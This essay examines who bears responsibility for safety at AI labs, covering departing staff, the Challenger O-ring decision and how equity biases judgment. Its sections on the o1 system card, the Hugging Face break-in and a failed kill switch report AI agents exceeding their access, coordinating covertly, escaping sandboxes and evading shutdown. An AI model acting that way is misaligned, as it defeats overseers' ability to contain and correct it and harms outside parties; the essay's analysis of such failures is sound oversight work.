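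The salesperson in the example knew about the debt collector but had no way to change the model's behaviour, and the people who could have changed it didn't know about the debt collector. Some of them have a better excuse than others. Once the salesperson has heard the recordings, she knows what is happening, and she can tell the tester or hold up the contract. If she does neither, she is at least reckless. The person who collected the data has a much better excuse, though she might have asked whether anybody wanted the fraud scripts.

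Leaving responsibility to the customer makes even less sense if the danger is losing control of the AI, because that could happen before there is a customer. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. A pretraining researcher who fears this kind of accident can't say that the outcome depends entirely on how somebody later uses her model.

### What former OpenAI staff describe

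Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its AGI Readiness team. The team considered the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and how to reduce them. In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that while she was there the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products.

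Campbell left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved her AGI Readiness team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. The company let members look for other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was distributing the AGI Readiness staff among other teams. A safety researcher who works beside product engineers may hear about a problem sooner, but she will probably see mostly that team's problems, whereas the AGI Readiness team had been paid to think about the whole system.

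An unnamed former employee said that details of safety procedures were "very siloed". The employee could never really tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

Campbell also objected that OpenAI had launched test versions of ChatGPT in India, through its partnership with Microsoft, without first getting safety or board approval. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that she thought this mattered even if the versions were perfectly safe, because people need to know that the company reliably follows its procedures. Her point is especially important for engineers in narrow roles, who rely on other teams' reviews and can't tell from their own work whether those reviews took place.

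Campbell was a witness for one side, and people who leave because their team has closed are likely to be more critical than those who stay. She had also been one of 12 former employees, most of them from safety or policy roles, who asked the court to hear their views on the case (Fortune, 2025). But another of the 12 told Fortune that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares.

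Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. He considers it a misconception that the company lacks commitment to safety. Dataconomy's *A former engineer reveals what it's really like inside OpenAI* (2025) reports his view that people there focus mainly on practical problems such as hate speech and abuse.

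He and Campbell could both be right. Widder and Nafus found that engineers paid most attention to harms that the public already knew about and that a team could treat as a separate task, such as privacy and narrow kinds of bias. Hate speech is one such problem, because a team can build a filter and measure how much gets past it. No single team can do the same for the question of whether the company should be building AGI at its present speed, so a lab could employ many people on safety without making it anyone's job to ask that question.

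### Does a safety team excuse everyone else?

Nobody can oversee everything, which is a strong defence of dividing labour. Widder and Nafus accept that having everyone do everything would be poor management. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that developers couldn't do a full ethical analysis without training and help, and suggested that companies might hire specialists. The companies they studied already handled computer security this way. Several respondents just followed corporate policy on it, and few people would call that a moral failing.

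Specialists may also be in a better position to object. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, report that developers at conferences often asked them whether to risk their jobs over work the developers considered unethical. Management may ignore a developer who complains, or threaten to replace her. The paper proposes a binding professional code for AI, like medicine's, partly because an employer would then struggle to find someone else willing to do what she had refused. This would weaken the replaceability argument only if nearly everyone with the necessary skills accepted the code.

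A hypothetical example illustrates what a lab gains from a safety team and how it could lose that benefit. Suppose ten engineers work close to a dangerous fault, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of noticing it.

| Chance that each engineer notices | Chance that the safety team notices | Chance that somebody notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | No safety team | 40 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 76 per cent |
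| 1 per cent | 60 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 20 per cent | 28 per cent |

A lab with a good safety team is safer than one with ten watchful engineers and no team, even if having the team makes the engineers much less watchful. But if the team is weak and everyone trusts it anyway, the lab would be safer without it. On these figures, the team has to catch about a third of such faults to make up for the engineers' lost attention. Engineers who sit together tend to overlook the same things, so the 40 per cent is probably too high.

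A team's safety testing may be weak because the team has too little time. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI staff had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, released in 2024. That may have been enough, but an engineer who hears only that the model passed can't tell how much her colleagues had time to check.

There is less evidence on whether safety teams make other people less watchful. The developer of the medical system told Vakkuri and colleagues that strict regulations led the company to think about ethics "even less", since the rules had already settled so much. Yet of all the respondents, this developer felt the most personal responsibility. The data scientists in the 2025 study ignored an active team of specialists, but the study included no similar organisation without such a team, so they might have been just as indifferent without one. One of Widder and Nafus's participants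 didn't mention specialists. He had no time set aside for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

The low status of ethics work may do more damage than specialisation. Several participants regarded ethics assessments as tedious paperwork, and some teams gave them to contractors. The contractors had to answer questions about a system that other people had designed, and had little authority to change it. By contrast, the best-placed safety staff at frontier labs are presumably senior researchers who can argue with the people planning a launch.

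An engineer can reasonably rely on such a team to test for dangers she doesn't understand, but the team won't know what only she has seen unless she tells them. In the invented example, the post-training worker noticed that people preferred persuasive answers, and telling the tester would have taken her a few minutes. Widder and Nafus suggest that a model should come with a written description, to which each group adds what it knows about the model's flaws and uses. The tester and the salesperson could then have read about the fraud scripts, the persuasive answers and the debt collector in that description, though one of them would still have needed the authority to stop the sale.

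## David Robinson and the routine of launch safety reports at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes a system card for each major model, describing what the model can do, how it misbehaved in tests and what the company did about it. David Robinson led the writing of these safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. On 3 October The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

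Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and was, by his account, one of its longest-serving employees. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages the risks of its most advanced models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, names him as lead writer of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

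Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, he led the people who learned from the technical teams how a model worked and what might go wrong with it, and then explained this to outsiders. He therefore saw more of the whole system than an engineer working on one module, but he depended on what the other teams told him.

Robinson does not accuse anyone of wanting harm. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He complains that they still don't take enough care when working the way OpenAI works.

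### Trial and error

OpenAI uses iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for faults in use, and corrects them in that system or its successor. Millions of users will try things that no tester would think of, and a company that waited until it had found every fault would never release anything. Robinson told NPR that the method worked well for chatbots, according to the transcript in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). He objects to using it for agents that act in the world.

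Robinson's central argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. The method is therefore only as safe as the worst failure it might produce.

A company could get better at preventing failures and still become more dangerous. Suppose each of its early launches has a 10 per cent chance of a failure that harms 100 people. Years later, experience has cut the chance to 5 per cent, but the models can do so much more that a failure would harm 10,000. The expected harm from each launch has risen from 10 people to 500, though anyone looking only at the failure rate would think the company had become twice as safe.

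The Israeli newspaper Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that Robinson also cites a warning about loss of control from Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Robinson wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," arguing that the industry can't count on fixing its mistakes afterwards if the loss of control could be irreversible.

Mowshowitz describes Robinson as not very worried about extinction. When NPR asked him for a disaster that could happen soon, Robinson talked about attacks on the computers that run power and water supplies. He added that loss of control worries him most, though he thinks it is still some way off. According to Talking Points Memo, he joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomers, and can no longer be sure that the warnings of catastrophe are wrong.

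Much of his case would hold even if they were. In the interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, tells Mounk that the risk of AI wiping out humanity is about the same as the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. Someone who agrees with Kaplan can still want a company to test a system properly before anyone uses it in a power station.

### How a known problem becomes an accepted one

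Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it continued to train and deploy them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). He described frantic activity, a lot of adrenaline, and people working at the limit of their reserves. He compared a launch to a ballet because so many different jobs had to come together.

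A warning could easily get lost in such a routine. A tester finds that a model sometimes does something it shouldn't. Her colleagues measure how often it happens and add a filter or some extra training, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A writer describes what remains, and a manager decides that the company can accept it. Each of them has done the job well, but by the end her colleagues are discussing the wording of a paragraph due before the launch instead of the tester's question, which was whether the model was safe to release.

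OpenAI's system card for its o1 models, published in September 2024, contains an early example. The company was testing whether the model could hack into a target computer and read a secret phrase stored there. A bug stopped the target from starting. The model searched the network and found that someone had accidentally left open the software that controlled the test machines. It used that software to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the secret phrase.

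In the card, OpenAI called the behaviour "benign", the sort of troubleshooting it expected from a model. It also acknowledged that the model had shown elements of power seeking, because it had gained access to more of the system when it couldn't reach its goal in the intended way. OpenAI fixed the error and explained that the model could not have escaped from the larger virtual machine around the test. OpenAI released a preview of o1 the same day.

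That decision was defensible. The model was a weak hacker by later standards, the outer barrier held, and OpenAI publicly disclosed something it could have kept quiet. Nobody has shown that the decision led to any later accident. But less than two years later, the outer barrier failed during another OpenAI hacking test with much more capable models.

Publishing a fault also affects how much blame a company deserves if the fault later causes harm, because a system card that describes the fault makes it hard for the company to claim that it was merely negligent. Companies shouldn't write fewer system cards for this reason, since customers and outside researchers need the information, but warning people about a risk doesn't justify taking it.

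### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a much older launch routine, NASA's, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had known for years about problems with the part that failed. Vaughan attributed the decision to launch to what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard, no disaster follows, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard.

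The part was a rubber seal called an O-ring. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in sections, and each joint between sections had two O-rings, about 7 millimetres thick, to keep hot gas from escaping, the second as a backup. In the original design, hot gas was never supposed to reach either ring, so any burnt rubber meant that the joint wasn't working as intended.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What they then accepted |
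| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten more than a millimetre into a first ring | A single fault, which better putty in the joint should cure |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged first rings in two joints | Some damage, provided it was shallower than a ring had survived in tests |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot had blown past first rings | Some leakage, since it was limited and the second ring was behind |
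| April 1985 | Gas had burnt through a first ring in one joint and damaged the second | A formal restriction on launching, which NASA waived for every later flight |

Each decision in the right-hand column made the next one easier. In 1981 any damage surprised engineers, but by 1985 they expected it and argued about whether a particular case was worse than the ones they had already accepted.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, attacked one of NASA's arguments for continuing to fly. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had burnt only a third of the way through a ring. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The beam wasn't supposed to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

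The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah spoke by phone with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida. The forecast for the morning was below freezing, and cold rubber springs back into a gap more slowly. The engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the rings on the January 1985 flight.

The engineers were right, but they argued their case badly because they compared only the flights with damage. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees, so NASA could reply that temperature didn't explain the damage. The commission later included the undamaged flights, and found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

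NASA officials objected strongly. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk among themselves. The engineers repeated their objections, but a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without asking the engineers to vote. Thiokol returned to the line and recommended launching. Nobody spoke when a NASA official asked whether anyone on the call disagreed.

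Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the rules, whereas the usual explanation was that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. After each sign of danger, NASA and Thiokol formally acknowledged the risk, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. The engineers had signed many of those acceptances themselves. When they came to believe that the cold was dangerous, they had to argue against years of their own paperwork. Their colleagues also expected them to prove that the shuttle would fail, although Thiokol normally had to show that it was safe to fly.

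### How far the comparison fits

OpenAI handled the 2024 hacking test in much the same way. Staff noticed something unexpected, investigated it, recorded it, judged it acceptable and released the model. Robinson also describes a confidence at OpenAI that resembles NASA's. Mint quotes him as writing that the company's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thought people who had succeeded through extreme confidence would find humility unnatural.

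A company can also change its safety standards because of what other companies do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. Even with those conditions, the clause gives OpenAI's staff a respectable reason to later accept launches they would now reject.

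But NASA departed from a clear standard, which was that gas should not touch the O-rings. AI companies have no such standard for much of what worries them. Nobody knows how often a model can deceive its testers before it becomes too dangerous to use, or how to design a model that never deceives them. Robinson told Klein that alignment is a science problem because "we don't know how" to solve it. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it may sometimes be making an ordinary judgment with limited knowledge rather than departing from a standard.

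NASA could not call a shuttle back once the boosters had lit, whereas OpenAI can usually withdraw or correct a model within hours. Trial and error is therefore much more reasonable for software, as long as the model hasn't already done something irreversible. But NASA kept flying the same joint, so it learned something from each flight about the next. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so the predecessor's safe record is weaker evidence than NASA had.

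Challenger is also a weaker guide than it seems in hindsight. Every organisation that runs complicated machines accepts some faults, and most of these never kill anybody. Vaughan chose a case in which the accepted fault was fatal. A researcher who examined all the accepted faults at NASA would have found many that looked just as alarming on paper and did no harm. Vaughan's work is a good reason to examine OpenAI's accepted faults, but nobody can use it to predict which of them will matter.

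### What the Hugging Face break-in showed about the company

An OpenAI test led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had put its agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and had assumed that about 1,200 agents would work separately. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised.

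OpenAI was also slow to notice. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI reported that it did not discover until the 20th that its agents had probably been responsible. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, wrote that the company "allowed" its models to conspire and escape. The word seems fair because, although nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another business, people had designed the test and chosen how closely to watch it.

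An employee of a frontier lab had raised a similar concern with outsiders more than two years earlier. The consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at frontier labs, for a report to the US State Department published in March 2024. The employee feared that their lab's containment measures were too weak to stop a very capable system from escaping. The remark was anonymous and may not have been about OpenAI.

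After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its security and, as Axios reported in August, paused some training for two weeks. But in September a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. Globes reports that the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls this a failed "kill switch". OpenAI stopped the training run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

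OpenAI stopped, which is better than what NASA did after April 1985, when it imposed a restriction and then waived it every time. The episode is also what Robinson means by trial and error, because the company learned that its shutdown didn't work when it needed it. Someone could have tested the shutdown beforehand with a false alarm.

Robinson wants the labs to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports. He gave NPR the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and pushes the wrong button. An airport has enough safeguards that one such mistake shouldn't cause a crash. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down.

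Engineers in those fields like adding safeguards so much because each one can sharply reduce the chance that everything fails. If a barrier fails once in 100 times, adding a second with the same failure rate reduces the chance of both failing to one in 10,000, but only if they fail independently. The shuttle had a second O-ring, but the cold stiffened both. A sandbox and a monitoring system might also fail together if the agent inside were clever enough to escape the sandbox and hide from the monitor. Robinson acknowledges that a model could become better at escaping than people are at containing it. He says people would then have to rely on the model wanting to do the right thing.

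His two proposals address different problems. Experts from aviation or nuclear power could help a lab find ordinary engineering failures, such as untested shutdowns and badly configured sandboxes. They can't tell it how to build a mind that will behave well when nobody is watching, so he wants new science on that problem before anyone builds a much more capable system. Mowshowitz agrees with both proposals but thinks that even a nuclear plant's safety culture would be inadequate for superintelligence.

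### OpenAI's answer, and the defence of iterative deployment

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices as its models improve. A spokesperson said it is making sure the models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". The company also said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It told Mint that it is working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

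There is good evidence for part of this. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a launch over a fault it had found beforehand, which critics say it doesn't do. The pauses in training are weaker evidence, since they came after agents had already got out.

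The reply doesn't explain how OpenAI decides that it needs to slow down. Thiokol's managers would also have said they didn't fly when it was unsafe. The people judging whether OpenAI can manage the model safely may be the same people who want to launch it, and they have accepted similar faults before.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July 2026, agreed with much of the essay. He described Robinson as sober and thoughtful, and not someone who had arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk. He called the essay's central criticism, that AI companies have taken too little from professional safety engineering, "substantial and correct". But he attributed the problem to how fast the models had changed. He said that practices that worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents, and that every company had to improve, not only OpenAI.

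Robinson also thinks the systems are far more dangerous than those of even six months before, which helps explain how he could oversee 12 launches and then object to the way the company launches. He told NPR he had joined to build tools that would help people get their work done and manage their calendars. If the old method suited the old models, he changed his mind when the facts changed, as one would hope from someone whose reasons were sincere. Mowshowitz is less forgiving about the timing, because he thinks a company that expects its models to improve should prepare before they do.

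An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment itself. "Iterative deployment was a massive success," roon wrote, adding that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale up much further, the company will have learned that from deploying this way. This argument has considerable merit. Before July 2026, a warning that hundreds of agents might coordinate an attack would have seemed far-fetched to many people. Aviation and nuclear power, the industries Robinson admires, also learned much of what they know from accidents that killed people.

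But they could learn from a plane crash because most people were not on board. The defence works for failures that leave someone able to correct the next version, but not for the irreversible ones that worry Christiano. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test, so nobody can credit the discovery to their release.

Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave the most useful reply. He said he regretted helping to popularise the term "iterative deployment". He told roon that people use it both for learning from use what a company can't learn in any other way and for releasing a product with flaws the company already knows about. He objected only to the second, which "doesn't actually speed up learning but just speeds up shipping", and said he should have realised that the term would give people licence to be sloppy.

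Suppose a company releases an agent that books travel and finds that users with two passports confuse it. No tester had thought of this, so the company learned something from the release. Now suppose testers had already found that the agent sometimes pays for a trip before the user confirms it, and managers released it anyway, intending to fix the fault in the next version. The managers already knew about the fault, so they learned very little from the customers who paid for unwanted flights. A manager could sincerely describe both releases as iterative deployment.

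The company could make the difference easier to see by sorting the faults in its system card accordingly. For each fault, it could state what it expected to learn by releasing the model anyway, and how bad the fault would have to become before it withdrew the model. Managers would still have to weigh the benefits, since a medicine with known side effects can be worth selling. But they would find it harder to raise the limit later without anyone noticing.

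Some readers distrusted Robinson's motives. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), commenters demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Robinson had also hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he insisted that the decision to speak was entirely his own. These are fair things to ask about, but they have little bearing on whether a shutdown system failed, and OpenAI itself had reported that failure.

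Robinson left OpenAI rather than stay and argue for different staffing and a different culture. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian article that draws on Business Insider, reports that he and his colleagues were so busy developing and testing the current systems that they had very little time for bigger changes, and that he decided outside pressure might do more.

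## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the effect of money on judgment

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026, a month before Robinson's essay. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

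According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic, but in his own post the three years cover both companies. He was at Anthropic for only four months and spent nearly all of that time on pretraining. He moved to safety research a week before he quit, but still had a "feeling of impending doom", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Many people called him a whistleblower, but he rejects the word because he revealed no company secrets and thinks he only said in public what AI researchers say in private (Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*).

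Coxon's accusation is also narrower than it sounds. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to happen because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

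That seems hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic is already irresponsible, but Coxon thinks the irresponsible step was joining the race. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he argued that anyone who rushes to solve alignment in time for superintelligence needs extraordinary confidence that there is no better option, and he thought there was one. He believed the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American labs to agree to slow down, though preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

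An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that it builds models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. The spokesperson's reply doesn't really answer the charge, because a company can have the industry's best safeguards and still move too fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to conceding the point by saying he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

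### How shares keep people in their jobs

When a lab hires a researcher, it usually promises her a salary and a grant of shares. The shares vest, meaning they become hers, in instalments over several years as long as she still works there. Nothing vests before a first date, called the cliff, which is often a year after she starts. Coxon says it is six months at Anthropic.

An employee keeps her vested shares even if she leaves, but she may not be able to sell them. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so she has to wait for the company to arrange a sale, usually called a tender offer, or to go public. After a company goes public, staff normally have to wait months longer before they can sell.

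Suppose a lab grants an engineer shares worth $2.4 million over four years. They vest at $50,000 a month, except that the first six months' worth vests all at once when she completes six months. The sums are invented, and the table ignores tax and changes in the share price.

| She leaves after | Shares she keeps | Shares she gives up | What two more months would have added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
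| 4 months | $0 | $2.4 million | $300,000 |
| 6 months | $300,000 | $2.1 million | $100,000 |
| 24 months | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $100,000 |
| 46 months | $2.3 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Resigning two months before the cliff is especially expensive because she loses $300,000, two-thirds of it for work she has already done.

A rising share price also makes it harder to leave later. If the price triples in her first two years, her unvested shares are worth $3.6 million instead of $1.2 million, and each further month she stays earns her $150,000 in shares. Her vested shares are also worth $3.6 million. She keeps those whether or not she leaves, but until she sells them, every 10 per cent fall in the price costs her $360,000. She may therefore lose money if she leaves and persuades the public that her old employer is dangerous.

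Coxon has not said how large his Anthropic grant was. His first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Free Press Journal reports that the financial loss barely affected his decision, which is easier to believe because he still had shares in OpenAI.

Some people want to get rid of their shares but can't. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months because he thought the labs were tremendously overvalued, and who still holds $700,000 of its equity. OpenAI refused for years to let employees donate their equity, and didn't allow it until November 2025, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025). At Anthropic, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's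 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

But staff don't always sell when they can. When Anthropic arranged a share sale in early 2026, employees offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026). They kept a large personal stake in the company's growth, possibly because they expected a better price once it went public.

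### When OpenAI could take vested shares back

Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or tell anyone that the agreement existed. If they didn't sign within 60 days, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity. Another clause let the company exclude former staff from its tender offers, so even those who kept their equity might never be able to sell it.

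Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the clause, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take vested equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but an employee deciding whether to speak had to go by what the documents allowed.

Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It removed the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit papers, and released those who had already signed unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Staff must still keep trade secrets. Since January 2026, a California law has also protected some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage such risks,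 so it may not protect a pretraining researcher, and it doesn't cover posts on X.

With the old agreement, OpenAI bought employees' silence directly. An employee who signed it might still have believed that OpenAI was reckless, but she would not have said so publicly. Ordinary vesting does not require silence, and any effect it has on what staff believe is harder to see.

### Being bought and being biased

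An engineer has been bought if she thinks the project should stop but works on it for the money. The start-up employee who put the chance of doom at 50 per cent and mentioned his nice house and car comes close to this. A biased engineer believes in the project, but partly because she gains from it. She gives more attention to reassuring reports than to alarming ones, and she'd be offended if anyone suggested that money had influenced her.

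If both lost their shares, the first would probably resign, but the second would still believe in the project and might keep working for her salary. She might take her willingness to stay as proof that she had never been biased, although the shares had helped form her belief.

Bias, like role separation, can lower the degree of fault. An engineer who does the work for money, knowing that she can't justify the risk, is reckless by her own account. If self-interest has instead lowered her estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to one in a million, she is negligent at most.

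Coxon accused his colleagues of something similar when he told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. An Anthropic employee who fears those rivals has a reason to work fast, and working fast also makes her richer. Her fear may still be well founded, but the money gives her a motive to examine it less carefully.

### The motorcyclist and the driver

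The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, devised an experiment to measure this kind of bias. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a payment, and both lost money for every five minutes they took. If they couldn't agree, they had to accept the figure a Texas judge had chosen after reading the same pages. The students played for real money, at one dollar for every $10,000 in the case.

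Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's figure and wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. In the first version, published in 1993, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the drivers', and their figures for a fair settlement were about $17,700 higher. The students had no reason to exaggerate, because nobody would see their answers during the bargaining, and a bonus for coming close to the judge's figure gave them a reason to guess accurately.

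Two later experiments tested what produced the gap, and what could shrink it.

| What the students did | Gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned their side before reading the papers (47 pairs) | $18,555 | 28 per cent |
| Learned their side after reading the papers (47 pairs) | $6,936 | 6 per cent |
| Followed the usual procedure (26 pairs) | $21,783 | 35 per cent |
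| Listed the weaknesses in their own case first (23 pairs) | $4,674 | 4 per cent |

Most of the gap therefore arose because students already had a side when they read the evidence. Warning them about the bias didn't help, because they thought it described the person they were bargaining with and didn't change their own guesses. Making them write down the weaknesses in their own case did help. A lab employee could easily do the same by writing down the best argument that her company is increasing the danger.

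A difference of $17,700 in the lawsuit was worth only $1.77 to the students, so people's judgment can be biased without a fortune at stake. But such small sums also make it hard to infer the effect of large amounts of equity. The experiments didn't separate the effect of money from the effect of being on a side, and a student told she is the motorcyclist may start rooting for him. If that was the main cause, an engineer with no shares could be just as biased in favour of her lab, and the staff of a charity that warns about AI could be biased in the other direction.

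The students also had only an hour or so with the problem, whereas a researcher has years to correct herself. But evidence from real negotiations suggests that experience doesn't remove the bias. The heads of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania bargained over pay regularly and knew their area well. When Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked them which nearby districts were comparable with theirs for setting pay, the unions chose districts where teachers earned on average about $700 a year more than in the districts the boards chose.

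Coxon's history resembles both halves of the first comparison. He read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how advanced AI could escape human control, while he was still at school, long before anyone paid him to build AI. At OpenAI he noticed that members of the safety team were leaving, but he assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI development if they had to. A friend argued that pretraining could be dangerous for the world and tried to persuade him to stop working on it, but he continued.

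His assumption about governments was convenient for somebody in his job, and he held it while OpenAI was giving him shares. It was also fairly common among people who owned none. Neither Coxon nor anyone else can say how much the money influenced him, as is usually true of one person's beliefs. The experimenters could detect the bias only by averaging over many students who had read identical papers.

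### What others objected to, and what they gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, faced a harder choice than Coxon did. He resigned in April 2024 because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he believed refusing would cost him equity he had already earned, worth about $1.7 million, which was most of what his family owned. OpenAI changed its policy the next month and he kept the equity, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

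Coxon gave up a promise of future shares, whereas Kokotajlo was ready to lose what he already had, which most people find more painful. Kokotajlo also got something specific in return, the right to criticise OpenAI. His choice is therefore strong evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show whether he was right about the company.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. PC Gamer quotes him as writing in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI. He praised Anthropic and planned to study poetry. He didn't say what he gave up by leaving. His letter is much weaker evidence against the company than Coxon's thread, because he didn't name a decision he thought Anthropic should have made differently.

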